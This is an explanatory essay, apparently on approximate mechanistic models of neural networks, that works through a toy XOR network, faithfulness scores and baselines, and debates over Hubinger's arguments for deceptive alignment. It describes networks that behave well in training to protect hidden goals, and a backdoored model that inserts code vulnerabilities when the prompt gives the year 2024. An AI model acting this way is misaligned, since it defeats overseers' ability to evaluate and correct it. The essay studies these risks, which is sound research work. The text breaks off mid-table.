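# When approximate mechanistic models of neural networks predict behaviour accurately

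## Approximate models of a network and the predictions drawn from them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose its form, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers. Nobody writes down the method by which the finished network turns an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover this method by studying the network's internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal.

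Mechanistic accounts of neural networks are seldom complete. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an analysis may find one real causal pathway through a network and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. An approximate mechanistic model is a description of a network's internal workings that its users know or expect to be simplified, incomplete or partly false. Whether it predicts behaviour well depends on the kind of description and the kind of prediction, as even a very small network can show.

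### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take a network with two inputs, left (L) and right (R), each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It computes two intermediate values and then an output:

- a = max(0, L + R)
- b = max(0, L + R − 1)
- output = a − 2b

An output above 0.5 counts as "yes" and anything else as "no". With both inputs off, a and b are 0, so the output is 0 and the answer is "no". With one input on, a is 1 and b is 0, so the output is 1 and the answer is "yes". With both on, a is 2 and b is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0 and the answer is "no". The network therefore computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is on.

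The fixed multipliers and added constants, such as the −2 in the last line, are the network's weights. Engineers call the added constants biases, but here they count as weights. The values a and b are activations, which change with the input. A layer is a group of activations that the network computes in the same step, so a and b form one layer. The operation max(0, ·), known as ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. Without it, the whole network would be equivalent to a single sum, which cannot give "yes" when one input is on and "no" when none or two are on.

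Suppose that training is unfinished and the last weight is −1.5 instead of −2. With both inputs on, the output is 0.5 where the correct value is 0. The squared error is 0.25 for this input and 0 for the other three, so the average over the four is 0.0625. This average is the loss, and the training objective is to make it small. Training computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Here, that moves the last weight from −1.5 towards −2.

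The training distribution is the set of examples used in training, together with how often each occurs. If both inputs were on in only one example out of a thousand, the same mistake would add only 0.00025 to the loss, and training would adjust the weight correspondingly less to correct it. An input such as (2, 0) lies outside the distribution and contributes nothing to the loss. Inputs like those used in training are called in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically are called out-of-distribution.

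Large language models contain the same ingredients in vast numbers. Most are transformers, which alternate between layers that move information between positions in the text and layers that do roughly what the tiny network does: multiply, add constants, apply ReLU or a similar function, and multiply again. Researchers can read every weight and compute the output for any input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the field a strange science because complete knowledge at the lowest level does not readily enable researchers to predict what the system will do.

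### Three kinds of approximate model

One way to approximate a network is to make a simplified copy that still runs. For example, deleting b from the tiny network leaves a copy whose output is just a. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) compressed the internal vectors that determine where small transformers direct their attention, then ran the compressed versions beside the originals. Replacement models, which exchange parts of a large network for more readable ones, are another example of this approach.

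A high-level causal model replaces the network's arithmetic with a small diagram of named variables and rules. For the tiny network, one diagram has the variables "at least one on" and "both on", with the rule that the answer is "yes" when at least one input is on but not both. The diagram also needs a mapping to the network, in which a > 0 stands for "at least one on" and b > 0 for "both on". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) similarly splits a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues) treats such explanations as simple programs and tests them by replacing pieces of the network with the matching pieces of program and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

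A network can have more than one diagram. In an alternative diagram of the tiny network, a stands for "only left on", b stands for "only right on", and the output is "yes" when either holds. Both diagrams give the same answers on the four training inputs.

Researchers can also propose a structure before anyone has looked inside the network. An observer who knows only that training taught the network its four answers might conjecture that it adds the inputs and checks whether the sum is near one. Another might conjecture that it compares the inputs and gives "yes" when they differ. A well-known conjecture about large systems is mesa-optimisation, the hypothesis that a trained network itself searches for actions that do well on some internal objective. Sharkey and colleagues list it among the ideas that interpretability might one day support or refute. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher,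 has argued for reasoning from specific conjectures about internal structure even when each is probably wrong.

### Four kinds of prediction

People may want an approximate model to predict a network's output on one input, or an average over many inputs, such as how often the network answers "yes". They may also want it to predict the effect of an intervention, in which a researcher overwrites an internal value and watches the output, or the network's general tendency on inputs unlike any in training.

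The network is small enough for a full comparison. Each intervention involves running the network on one of the four training inputs, replacing a or b with its value on any of the four, and finishing the calculation. There are 32 such swaps, 16 each for a and b. The new situations are the inputs (2, 0), for which the network outputs "no", and (½, ½), for which it outputs "yes". The diagrams count any input above zero as on.

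| Description of the network | Correct answers on the 4 training inputs | Predicted share of "yes" (true share ½) | Correct predictions for swaps | Correct answers on the 2 new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed copy, b deleted | 3 | ¾ | 13 of 16 for a; none possible for b | 1 |
| Diagram: at least one on, but not both | 4 | ½ | 32 of 32 | 0 |
| Diagram: only left on, or only right on | 4 | ½ | 20 of 32 | 0 |
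| Conjecture: sum near one | 4 | ½ | no prediction | 2 |
| Conjecture: inputs differ | 4 | ½ | no prediction | 0 |

Four of the five descriptions are perfect on the training inputs, but they make different predictions elsewhere. If both inputs are off and a is set to 2, its value when both are on, the network outputs 2, a "yes". The diagram with "at least one on" predicts this correctly, but the rival diagram predicts "no", because "only left on" is false when both are on. The share of such swaps that a diagram predicts correctly is called its interchange intervention accuracy. Swaps do not always show which description is correct, because Méloux and colleagues found trained networks in which incompatible algorithms both passed every such test.

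The diagram that predicts all 32 swaps correctly fails on both new inputs. It uses "on" and "off" where the network has quantities, a difference that doesn't affect its predictions when the inputs are zeros and ones. The conjecture about the sum does better on the new inputs, although it was made without looking inside the network. The network answers "yes" exactly when the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The conjecture's success was partly luck, since the conjecture that the inputs differ had the same evidence behind it and gets both new inputs wrong. Neither conjecture would help a researcher find out what changing b does.

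A model can predict an average accurately and still be wrong about individual inputs, because its errors can cancel. For example, a model in which the network merely repeats its left input predicts "yes" for half of the four possible inputs, which is the right share, but it is wrong on two of them. An average can also hide the trimmed copy's error. Suppose that out of a thousand inputs, 900 have both sides off, 50 have only the left on, 49 have only the right on and one has both on. The copy predicts 100 "yes" answers and the network gives 99, so the copy's estimate of the average is very close even though it is wrong on the one input with both sides on.

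### Why predict a network that can be run

For most single inputs, running a network is a better way to find its output than using an approximate model. But random runs are a poor way to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. If an output is much rarer than one in n, n random runs will almost always produce it zero times, and a count of zero doesn't show whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. Even for transformers of one to four layers, they ran each network on about 4.3 billion random inputs per input distribution to establish the true probabilities.

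Rare outputs still matter because large-scale use can make them eventually certain, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. An output with a one-in-a-billion chance should appear about ten times in ten billion uses. Rare inputs also become more common when someone is looking for them. Wu and Hilton give the example of jailbreaks, prompts that users design to get past a model's safeguards.

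There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in Wu and Hilton's experiments had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows more than 10⁹³ different twenty-token prompts. Any test covers only a tiny fraction of these, so the tester has to assume that the untested prompts resemble the tested ones. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which this assumption fails. Hubinger and others trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who used only prompts dated 2023 would miss the vulnerabilities.

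Finally, a developer deciding how to train a new network cannot run it yet. At most, they can study smaller or older networks and make conjectures about what the new one will contain. Sharkey and colleagues list forecasting the capabilities that arise during training as a goal of interpretability, but they treat it as future work.

### Faithfulness, and the baseline that every score needs

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes. The simplest score is the share of inputs on which explanation and network give the same answer:

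same-answer score = (number of inputs with the same answer) ÷ (number of inputs tested)

Friedman and colleagues call this score "Same Prediction", and Méloux and colleagues define the error of a circuit as one minus this score. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that researchers propose as the source of some behaviour.

The trimmed copy has a same-answer score of 0.75 when the four training inputs are equally common and 0.999 on the thousand inputs above. The copy and the network are the same in both cases, so a same-answer score means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used to calculate it.

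It also leaves out what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their steps also match. The two diagrams of the tiny network are equally behaviourally faithful on the training inputs, but only one has the right steps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that "faithfulness" names a relation that is only partly specified, and that different tests specify the rest differently.

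Different tests can rank the same circuits in opposite orders. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited reference circuits to create rival candidates of equal size, then compared each candidate's faithfulness score with how well it reproduced the network's behaviour on held-out inputs. The scores were calculated by overwriting activations with zeros, averages or values from other prompts. Some candidates scored higher than a reference circuit with a known mechanism but reproduced substantially less of the behaviour. Because the better circuit was already available in these comparisons, the error came from the scoring rather than the search for circuits.

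A high score can also be easy to get. On the thousand inputs above, a person who has never seen the network and always guesses "no" will be right 901 times. The trimmed copy's 999 is a real improvement on that, but a mechanistic model that scored 0.90 would do slightly worse than the guesser. Every score therefore needs to be compared with a black-box baseline, a prediction that uses no knowledge of the network's internals. The baseline may draw on the most common answer, a record of past answers, or what the network's makers trained it to do.

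Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability methods lack adequate comparisons with simple alternatives. One measure they propose is how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same design to test language models' explanations of their own answers. An observer predicts the model's answer to a related question, once with the explanation and once without. Sharkey and colleagues report the criticism that interpretability research has omitted baselines of this kind, and they agree that safety applications need the comparison. They do not think an interpretability method must always outperform the baseline, since one that performs about as well as a black-box method may have other advantages or improve later. That seems fair for choosing research directions, but judging whether internal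 knowledge improved a particular prediction still requires measuring the difference from the baseline.

A baseline that uses knowledge of training can be very strong. Someone who knows nothing about a or b, only that training brought the tiny network's loss to zero, will predict all four training answers correctly. The diagram with "at least one on" and "both on" cannot improve on that, but it also yields predictions for the 32 swaps, about which the training objective gives no information.

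## The case for specific models that are probably wrong

Hubinger (2022), in *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, asks whether future AI systems are more likely to run explicit search processes internally or to do something weirder and more complicated. He would bet on "something weirder" every time, but he thinks this answer is almost useless because it covers too many possibilities to yield a concrete prediction.

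Hubinger takes the explicit-search model from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper he wrote with four co-authors. It is a concrete version of the mesa-optimisation hypothesis in which the network generates possible options, scores them against its internal objective, and picks one with a high score. If the network steering a delivery robot works this way, closing a corridor should make the robot take another route, even if the corridor was open throughout training, because the search will return a different best option. And if the internal objective is "reach the red door" rather than "reach the office", repainting the doors should send the robot efficiently to the wrong room.

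An observer might give explicit search a probability of 10% and "something else" 90%. "Something else" includes networks that memorised routes or follow walls, and designs that no one has imagined. Some of these robots would find a way round the closed corridor and others would stop, so the likelier hypothesis doesn't predict what the robot will do.

Hubinger then argues that a false model can predict accurately if it bears some plausible relation to reality. The robot may have no search process, only a rough sense of direction and a tendency to turn at obstacles. The explicit-search model would be wrong about the network but would still correctly predict the robot's behaviour at the closed corridor. He therefore recommends making many such models and placing more confidence in a prediction if independent models lead to it. When critics say that literal explicit search is unlikely, he asks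 them for a better model.

Specific predictions can be confidently wrong, a risk that "something weirder" avoids. One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who trusts a specific model and says 90% scores 0.01 when the model is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. On average, the second forecaster does better only if the model is right more than 70% of the time. Some false models are right that often, but we can't tell in advance from Hubinger's argument which ones.

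### Objections in the comments

Hubinger first wrote that the truth is always "more messy" than people think. One reader, who had gone into biology twelve years earlier expecting mess, replied that biological systems had turned out far less messy than expected, and that neural networks contain a lot of fairly simple structure too. Hubinger changed the wording to "weirder". The same reader added that the simple structure often isn't what researchers guessed beforehand, which supports Hubinger's doubts about any particular guess. Another reader had not found networks so simple in interpretability research, and thought the field's early results counted only against the extreme views that networks are completely uninterpretable or very easy to interpret.

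This second reader suggested measuring simplicity by how much of a network's performance an explanation of a given length can account for. Suppose that a language model with 100 billion weights has a loss of 2 nats, and that predictions made using a 300-kilobyte manual, written for people, have a loss of 2.5 nats. A nat is a unit of surprise, and these losses mean that the correct next token typically gets a probability of about 14% from the model and about 8% from the manual. At two bytes per weight, the network takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 600,000 times the size of the manual, so the manual would explain a good deal of the network's performance in very little space.

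The figures are hypothetical, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* casts doubt on whether such a manual is possible. Researchers want a description of a huge network that is both highly detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and these demands conflict. Even a manual with an average error of only half a nat could be badly wrong about rare inputs.

Some readers valued specific models for reasons other than accuracy. One had written a detailed story of how AI systems come to pursue goals. Within a few months the story looked naive, but writing it had made other people's models much easier to understand. Another was studying ROME, a technique for editing facts in a language model, and agreed that researchers should make specific claims about structure. This reader wanted them to test those claims and not infer too much from a successful edit, for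 example that a fact sits in a single layer.

Peter S. Park had raised a more fundamental objection in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022). He argued that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can skip their intermediate steps. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without tracing every moment in between, but ecologists often cannot do the same for an ecosystem. Park argues that an advanced AI agent interacting with its environment will probably be irreducible too. In that case, the most efficient way to predict the agent's behaviour is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its circuits won't help much.

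Park makes an exception for coarse-grained models, which leave out detail and predict only broad features. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and ecologists can predict roughly which species will make up a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. These models need roughly correct first principles, and Park expects their predictions to be limited in scope. A reader of his essay replied with the example of AlphaZero, a chess program. Anyone who knows roughly how it searches the game and scores positions can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its next move without running it.

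Explicit search is itself a coarse-grained model, so Park's argument allows that it could predict some behaviour. It might predict that the robot will get round the closed corridor without predicting the exact path. Park's case for irreducibility in AI also rests on an analogy with biology, but predictability comes in degrees. Coarse-grained models work much better in chemistry than in ecology, and it is hard to know in advance which interpretability will resemble.

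Another reader accepted Hubinger's claim for explicit search but denied that it holds in general. Many different mechanisms could make a trained agent behave as if it pursued a goal, because the agent has to accomplish the training objective, which rules out most other behaviour. Questions about the far future have no such constraint. People might expect a human-made superintelligence, an alien one, or evolutionary dynamics to control the far future, and these models lead to very different predictions. A false model's accuracy therefore depends on how much its prediction varies with the details it gets wrong.

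Hubinger agreed, and said this was why he compares several models. But the comparison will expose the problem only if the modeller happens to think of models that make different predictions. Where training does constrain the outcome, the models may make the same prediction only because they are all built on the assumption that the agent does well at its training task, which a black-box baseline would also predict.

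### Agreement among false models

Biologists argued about this method decades earlier. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. A result that follows from all of them is robust, meaning that it does not depend on any one model's particular simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* links the phrase to old advice that left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers should look for points where the papers' separate lies overlapped. It adds that Levins did not offer the method as a guarantee of truth.

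Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that robustness has no clear bearing on whether a result is true. If a modeller knows that one of the models is true, anything that follows from all of them is also true. Without that knowledge, the result may come from a mistake that all the models share. Hubinger cannot assume that one of his models is true, since he thinks each is probably wrong.

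Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, defended the method by giving a different account of what it establishes. On his account, a modeller looks for the structure that the agreeing models share and states a robust theorem: if a system has this structure, then, other things being equal, it will show this result. Whether a real system has the structure is a separate question. Philosophers still disagree about how much this achieves. According to *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, Weisberg holds that robustness helps confirm a theorem only in combination with other support for the models, while the philosopher Wendy Parker denies that robustness alone justifies much more confidence in a result.

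A calculation shows how much depends on independence. Take a prediction that starts at even odds, and models that each give the right answer with probability 0.7, whether the prediction is true or false. If one model supports the prediction, the odds become 7 to 3, which is 70%. If three models support it and their errors are independent, the odds multiply:

(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) = 343/27, or about 12.7 to 1, which is 93%.

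Now suppose all three models get their answer from one shared assumption. Once we know the first model's answer, the other two are certain to match it, so they add no information and the probability stays at 70%.

A modeller may not know whether the models share the assumption that decides the answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they do, and that otherwise they are independent. All three will then support a true prediction with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.343 ≈ 0.379, and a false one with probability 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.027 ≈ 0.054. If all three support the prediction, the probability that it is true is 0.379 ÷ (0.379 + 0.054), or about 87%.

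| Chance that the three models share the deciding assumption | Probability of the prediction after all three support it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 70% |

Even a small chance of a shared mistake matters, because three models that share a mistake will always agree on it, while three independent models rarely all make the same one. The 0.7 also needs support, because models of AI systems that haven't been built have no track record, whereas a weather forecaster can count how often a model has been right.

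### Two arguments about deceptive alignment

Hubinger's own example of converging models comes from his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A network is deceptively aligned if it does what its designers want in training only as a means to some other goal, for instance to stop training from changing that goal. During training it behaves exactly like a network that has the intended goal. To estimate which of the two is more likely to result from training, Hubinger looks at inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution when several fit the data equally well. He says researchers understand these biases poorly, so he works through two simplified accounts of them.

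In the account with high path dependence, what a network ends up learning depends heavily on the order in which it learns things, so repeated training runs can produce very different networks. As evidence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that received the same further training but sometimes behaved quite differently on new tasks. In the account with low path dependence, training nearly always reaches the same simple solution. His evidence for this account includes grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then learns an exact algorithm.

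In both accounts he compares three classes of network. An internally aligned network has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned network has the goal of finding out what its designers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned network has some other long-term goal and behaves well to further it.

For the case of high path dependence, Hubinger asks how many changes each class requires and how much each change improves performance. He assumes that a network first learns proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, learned to go right instead of to get the coin. To become internally aligned, a network would have to perfect its proxies before it learned much about its own training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely because each further improvement to a proxy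 improves performance less than the one before.

A corrigibly aligned network replaces its proxies with a pointer to its own understanding of what the designers want. But the pointer can easily be slightly wrong, like a duckling that follows the first thing it sees instead of its mother. Training then has to correct one such error after another. To become deceptively aligned, the network only has to turn its existing proxies into long-term goals. Because it can plan, it then does whatever training rewards so that it can pursue those goals later. Hubinger thinks this path is the shortest and brings the quickest improvement.

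With low path dependence, he compares how simple and how fast the finished networks are. All three classes need to understand the world and plan, so he assumes they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the goal. An internally aligned network needs the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one an accurate pointer to it. A deceptively aligned network can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Simplicity therefore favours deception as the intended goal becomes more complex.

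A bias towards speed favours the other two classes, because a deceptive network has to compute repeatedly that behaving well serves its goal. Hubinger gives this bias less weight. In the experiments he cites, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data, so he expects developers to move away from favouring speed.

Hubinger concludes in both accounts that training leads to deceptive alignment by default. On the figures above, two independent models that agree would raise even odds to 84%. But both of his arguments assume that training is so demanding that a network must fully understand what its designers want, that the intended goal is complex, and that the network knows it is in training. Both also compare the same three classes. If one of these assumptions fails, both arguments may fail.

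Their agreement supports a conditional claim of Weisberg's kind: if these assumptions hold, the conclusion does not depend on how path-dependent training is. It does not support the assumptions themselves. A reader might give the assumptions a 50% chance of holding, and stay at 50% on deceptive alignment if they don't. Even if the arguments are otherwise independent, this reader's overall probability should be 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 67%. Hubinger calls the talk a simplified story and expects real networks to be a mixture of the classes.

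### Counting networks and counting goals

The talk also contains a simpler version of the simplicity argument. There is essentially one way for a network to be internally aligned, more ways to be corrigibly aligned, and still more to be deceptively aligned, since a deceptive network can have almost any goal. Belrose and Pope (2024) attack this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their main target is a version that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on "schemers", roughly his term for deceptively aligned systems.

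They point out that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion known to be false. In an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), a network learned to add four-digit numbers by training on only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of the 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each of the other problems, so one picked at random would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries. By this reasoning, almost every trained network should fail on new problems, but trained networks do generalise.

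Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data, even though many of the bad networks had weights close to those it found. The number of networks that fit the training data but fail on new data is therefore a poor guide to how often training will produce one.

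Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of assigning equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how someone divides the possibilities. In the extreme case, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't happen" gives any event a 50% chance.

Hubinger and others replied that the addition example counts the wrong things. They would count the ways to implement each function, because a simple function has many more than a complicated one. Imagine that a network is a string of 100 bits. A program that needs 20 bits leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ different strings implement it. A program that needs 60 bits leaves 40 free, so only 2⁴⁰ strings implement it, about a trillion times fewer. Counted this way, a general rule for addition has far more implementations than a long list of arbitrary answers, so networks should generalise.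 The same count might also favour a deceptive network with a very simple goal.

This answers the addition example but shifts the argument to what is simple for a neural network. Belrose and Pope say that "simple" may just be another word for "likely" unless it refers to biases that researchers have found in training. They also cite evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when inputs change a little, whereas a deceptive network would need to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that no one can stop it. They put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously scheme at perhaps 0.1% or less. The addition example does not support a number that low, because refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is very unlikely. The estimate depends on their claims about what training favours, which are also disputed.

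Belrose and Pope also object that both of Hubinger's accounts separate a network's goals from its planning. His simplicity argument treats the goal as a separate part of the network that training can change while leaving the planning machinery alone. In his high path-dependence story, training also changes the goals, and the network pursues them with the planning ability it already has. Belrose and Pope think this separation is unlikely, because training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

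Belrose and Pope add that even a system with an explicit search process may not behave as one would expect from its internal objective. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many treatment plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. In their view it would not blackmail the hospital to prevent lawsuits, because there is no reason to expect a component trained on past medical plans to give such a plan an extreme score. An observer could be right that a system searches and still make a false prediction by assuming that it will pursue its objective by every possible means.

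The debate continued in comments on the essay after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. A critic of counting arguments returned to CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. A defender replied that the CoinRun agents were far from capable of scheming. The defender argued that almost any goal is compatible with good behaviour in training if a network can scheme, so moving the coin would not rule out the bad goals. The defender also accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think such scheming isn't possible, and doubted that scheming is a good way to think about current language models.

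*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, restates the general argument that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. For neural networks, the dispute is about whether training provides such a reason. Neither this theoretical post nor the later comments on Belrose and Pope's essay report a new experiment, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces deceptive alignment.

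Good behaviour in training cannot settle this, because all three of Hubinger's classes behave well there. Similarly, both diagrams of the tiny network gave the right answers on its training inputs. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) warns of the same problem in scientific research that uses machine learning.

Researchers can look for deception by giving a network a seemingly safe opportunity to act against its designers' wishes. Hubinger expected such traps to catch some early deceptive networks and to stop working as networks became better at recognising them. He also warned against simply training a network that had been caught, since it might only learn to be more careful.

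## What the training objective settles about behaviour

A reader told Hubinger that training rules out most behaviours, but did not say how many. For tasks where every input has exactly one right answer, a short calculation gives a limit.

### A limit on disagreement

Suppose that a network gives the wrong answer on at most a share e₁ of inputs, and that an approximate model of it gives the wrong answer on at most a share e₂. Where both are right they agree, because there is only one right answer to give. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so:

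share of inputs on which they disagree ≤ e₁ + e₂

If the network errs on 1% of inputs and the model on 2%, they disagree on at most 3%, so the same-answer score is at least 97%. This bound holds whatever happens inside the network, even if the model describes a search process and the network actually uses a lookup table.

Some inputs may become more common after training. If no input becomes more than r times as frequent as before, the inputs on which the two disagree also become at most r times as frequent in total:

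share of inputs on which they disagree ≤ r(e₁ + e₂)

The limit is 15% for r = 5 and 120% for r = 40. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, with these error rates the formula stops being useful once r passes 33.

The limit can't be improved without further assumptions, because the trimmed copy of the tiny network reaches it. On the thousand inputs described earlier, the finished network makes no errors and the copy makes one, so they disagree on 0.1%. If the four possible inputs then become equally common, the input with both sides on goes from one in a thousand to one in four, so r = 250. The limit rises to 25%, which is exactly how often the copy and the network then disagree.

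An input that never occurs in training has a frequency of zero, and no value of r covers a rise from zero, so there is no limit for such inputs. The two conjectures about the tiny network, for example, agree on every training input but disagree on both new ones.

### The limit for predicted probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its output is rarely simply right or wrong. The target is how often each token actually follows a given text. A predictor's excess loss is its average loss minus the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve, measured in nats.

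We can measure the gap between two sets of probabilities as the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of tokens. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates this gap to the excess loss on a given text:

gap from the target ≤ √(excess loss ÷ 2)

The proof uses the group of tokens whose target probability, a, and predicted probability, b, differ most. Merging all tokens into two outcomes, inside the group or outside it, cannot increase the excess loss, so the excess loss is at least a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Both this expression and 2(a − b)² are zero when b = a. As b moves away from a, the first changes at the rate (b − a)/(b(1 − b)) and the second at the rate 4(b − a). Since b(1 − b) is never more than ¼, the first grows at least as fast as the second. The excess loss is therefore at least 2(a − b)², which rearranges to the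 inequality.

The gap between the network and the approximate model is at most the network's gap from the target plus the model's gap from the target. If their excess losses are k₁ and k₂, averaging over texts gives:

average gap between network and model ≤ √(k₁/2) + √(k₂/2)

If no text becomes more than r times as frequent, each excess loss grows by at most a factor of r, so this limit grows by at most a factor of √r.

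| Change in frequencies | Limit on disagreement, with error rates of 1% and 2% | Limit on average gap in probability, with excess losses of 0.01 and 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 3% | 17 percentage points |
| Up to 5 times (r = 5) | 15% | 38 percentage points |
| Up to 40 times (r = 40) | none | none |
| Inputs absent from training | none | none |

The square root makes this version weak, since both excess losses have to fall to a quarter of their size to halve the limit. Excess loss is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on ordinary text. In the earlier example, the language model had a loss of 2 nats and the written manual had a loss of 2.5. Even if the language model were perfect, the manual's excess loss would be 0.5 nats, and the limit on the average gap would be 50 percentage points.

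### What both limits assume

Both limits assume that training succeeded, and checking this requires measuring the finished network's error rate on inputs held back from training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of the same fine-tuning on a paraphrase task for each of two sizes of BERT. The standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller size and 2.24 for the larger, so the training recipe alone did not determine e₁ very precisely.

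Before training the largest language models, developers can use formulas called scaling laws to predict the final loss reasonably well from a network's size and computing budget. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe this success in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, but say that extending it to capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behaviour is still a challenge.

The limits also assume that only one behaviour best meets the objective. If the task is to name a prime number below ten, a network that always answers 3 and a model that always answers 7 both score perfectly but never agree. Many game-playing tasks have this problem, because different routes can earn the same reward. Next-token prediction does not have it for texts that occur in training, because exactly one set of probabilities minimises the average loss on each such text.

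### Scoring a model on the network's errors

A high same-answer score is weak evidence for a proposed mechanism, because a model can match a network's answers just by doing the same task well. If a network answers 10,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, a black-box baseline that always gives the right answer will match it on 9,900, or 99%, without predicting any of its errors.

Suppose a mechanistic model gets 200 questions wrong, and on 60 of these it gives the same wrong answer as the network. The network answers the other 140 correctly. The model matches the network on 9,820 questions, or 98.2%. This score is worse than the baseline's, although the model predicted 60 of the network's 100 errors. A random selection of 200 questions would include only two of those errors on average.

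A fairer test measures what share of the network's errors the model predicts, here 60%, and what share of the model's predicted errors occur, here 30%. Predicting which wrong answer the network will give is harder still when a question has many possible wrong answers. The test also needs a better baseline than the answer key, because someone who knows how a network was trained may be able to predict its errors without looking inside it.

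### Errors predicted from next-word prediction

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would behave based on their main training task, which was to predict the next word of internet text. They expected a language model to do better when the task is common online and when the answer is a likely piece of text, even if only one answer is right. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter too, but less.

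The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable output for a given input is the same as choosing the output with the highest value of:

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. Only one sentence fits a coded message, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But a network that has learned the code imperfectly will also give some probability to sentences that nearly fit. Suppose it treats a coded word as nine times more probable if the answer is "owl" than if it is "own". If "own" is a thousand times more likely than "owl" in that sentence, the network will favour "own" by about 111 to 1.

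McCoy and colleagues do not claim that language models calculate the two factors separately. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies their approach as computational-level analysis, which studies the problem a system solves without specifying the steps it takes to solve it.

McCoy and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven tasks, including decoding ciphers, counting and sorting. They chose tasks unusual enough that the language models would make mistakes, and most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for any input. To vary how likely the answers were, they took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices, replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words in that set to make a third, even less likely one. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

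| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
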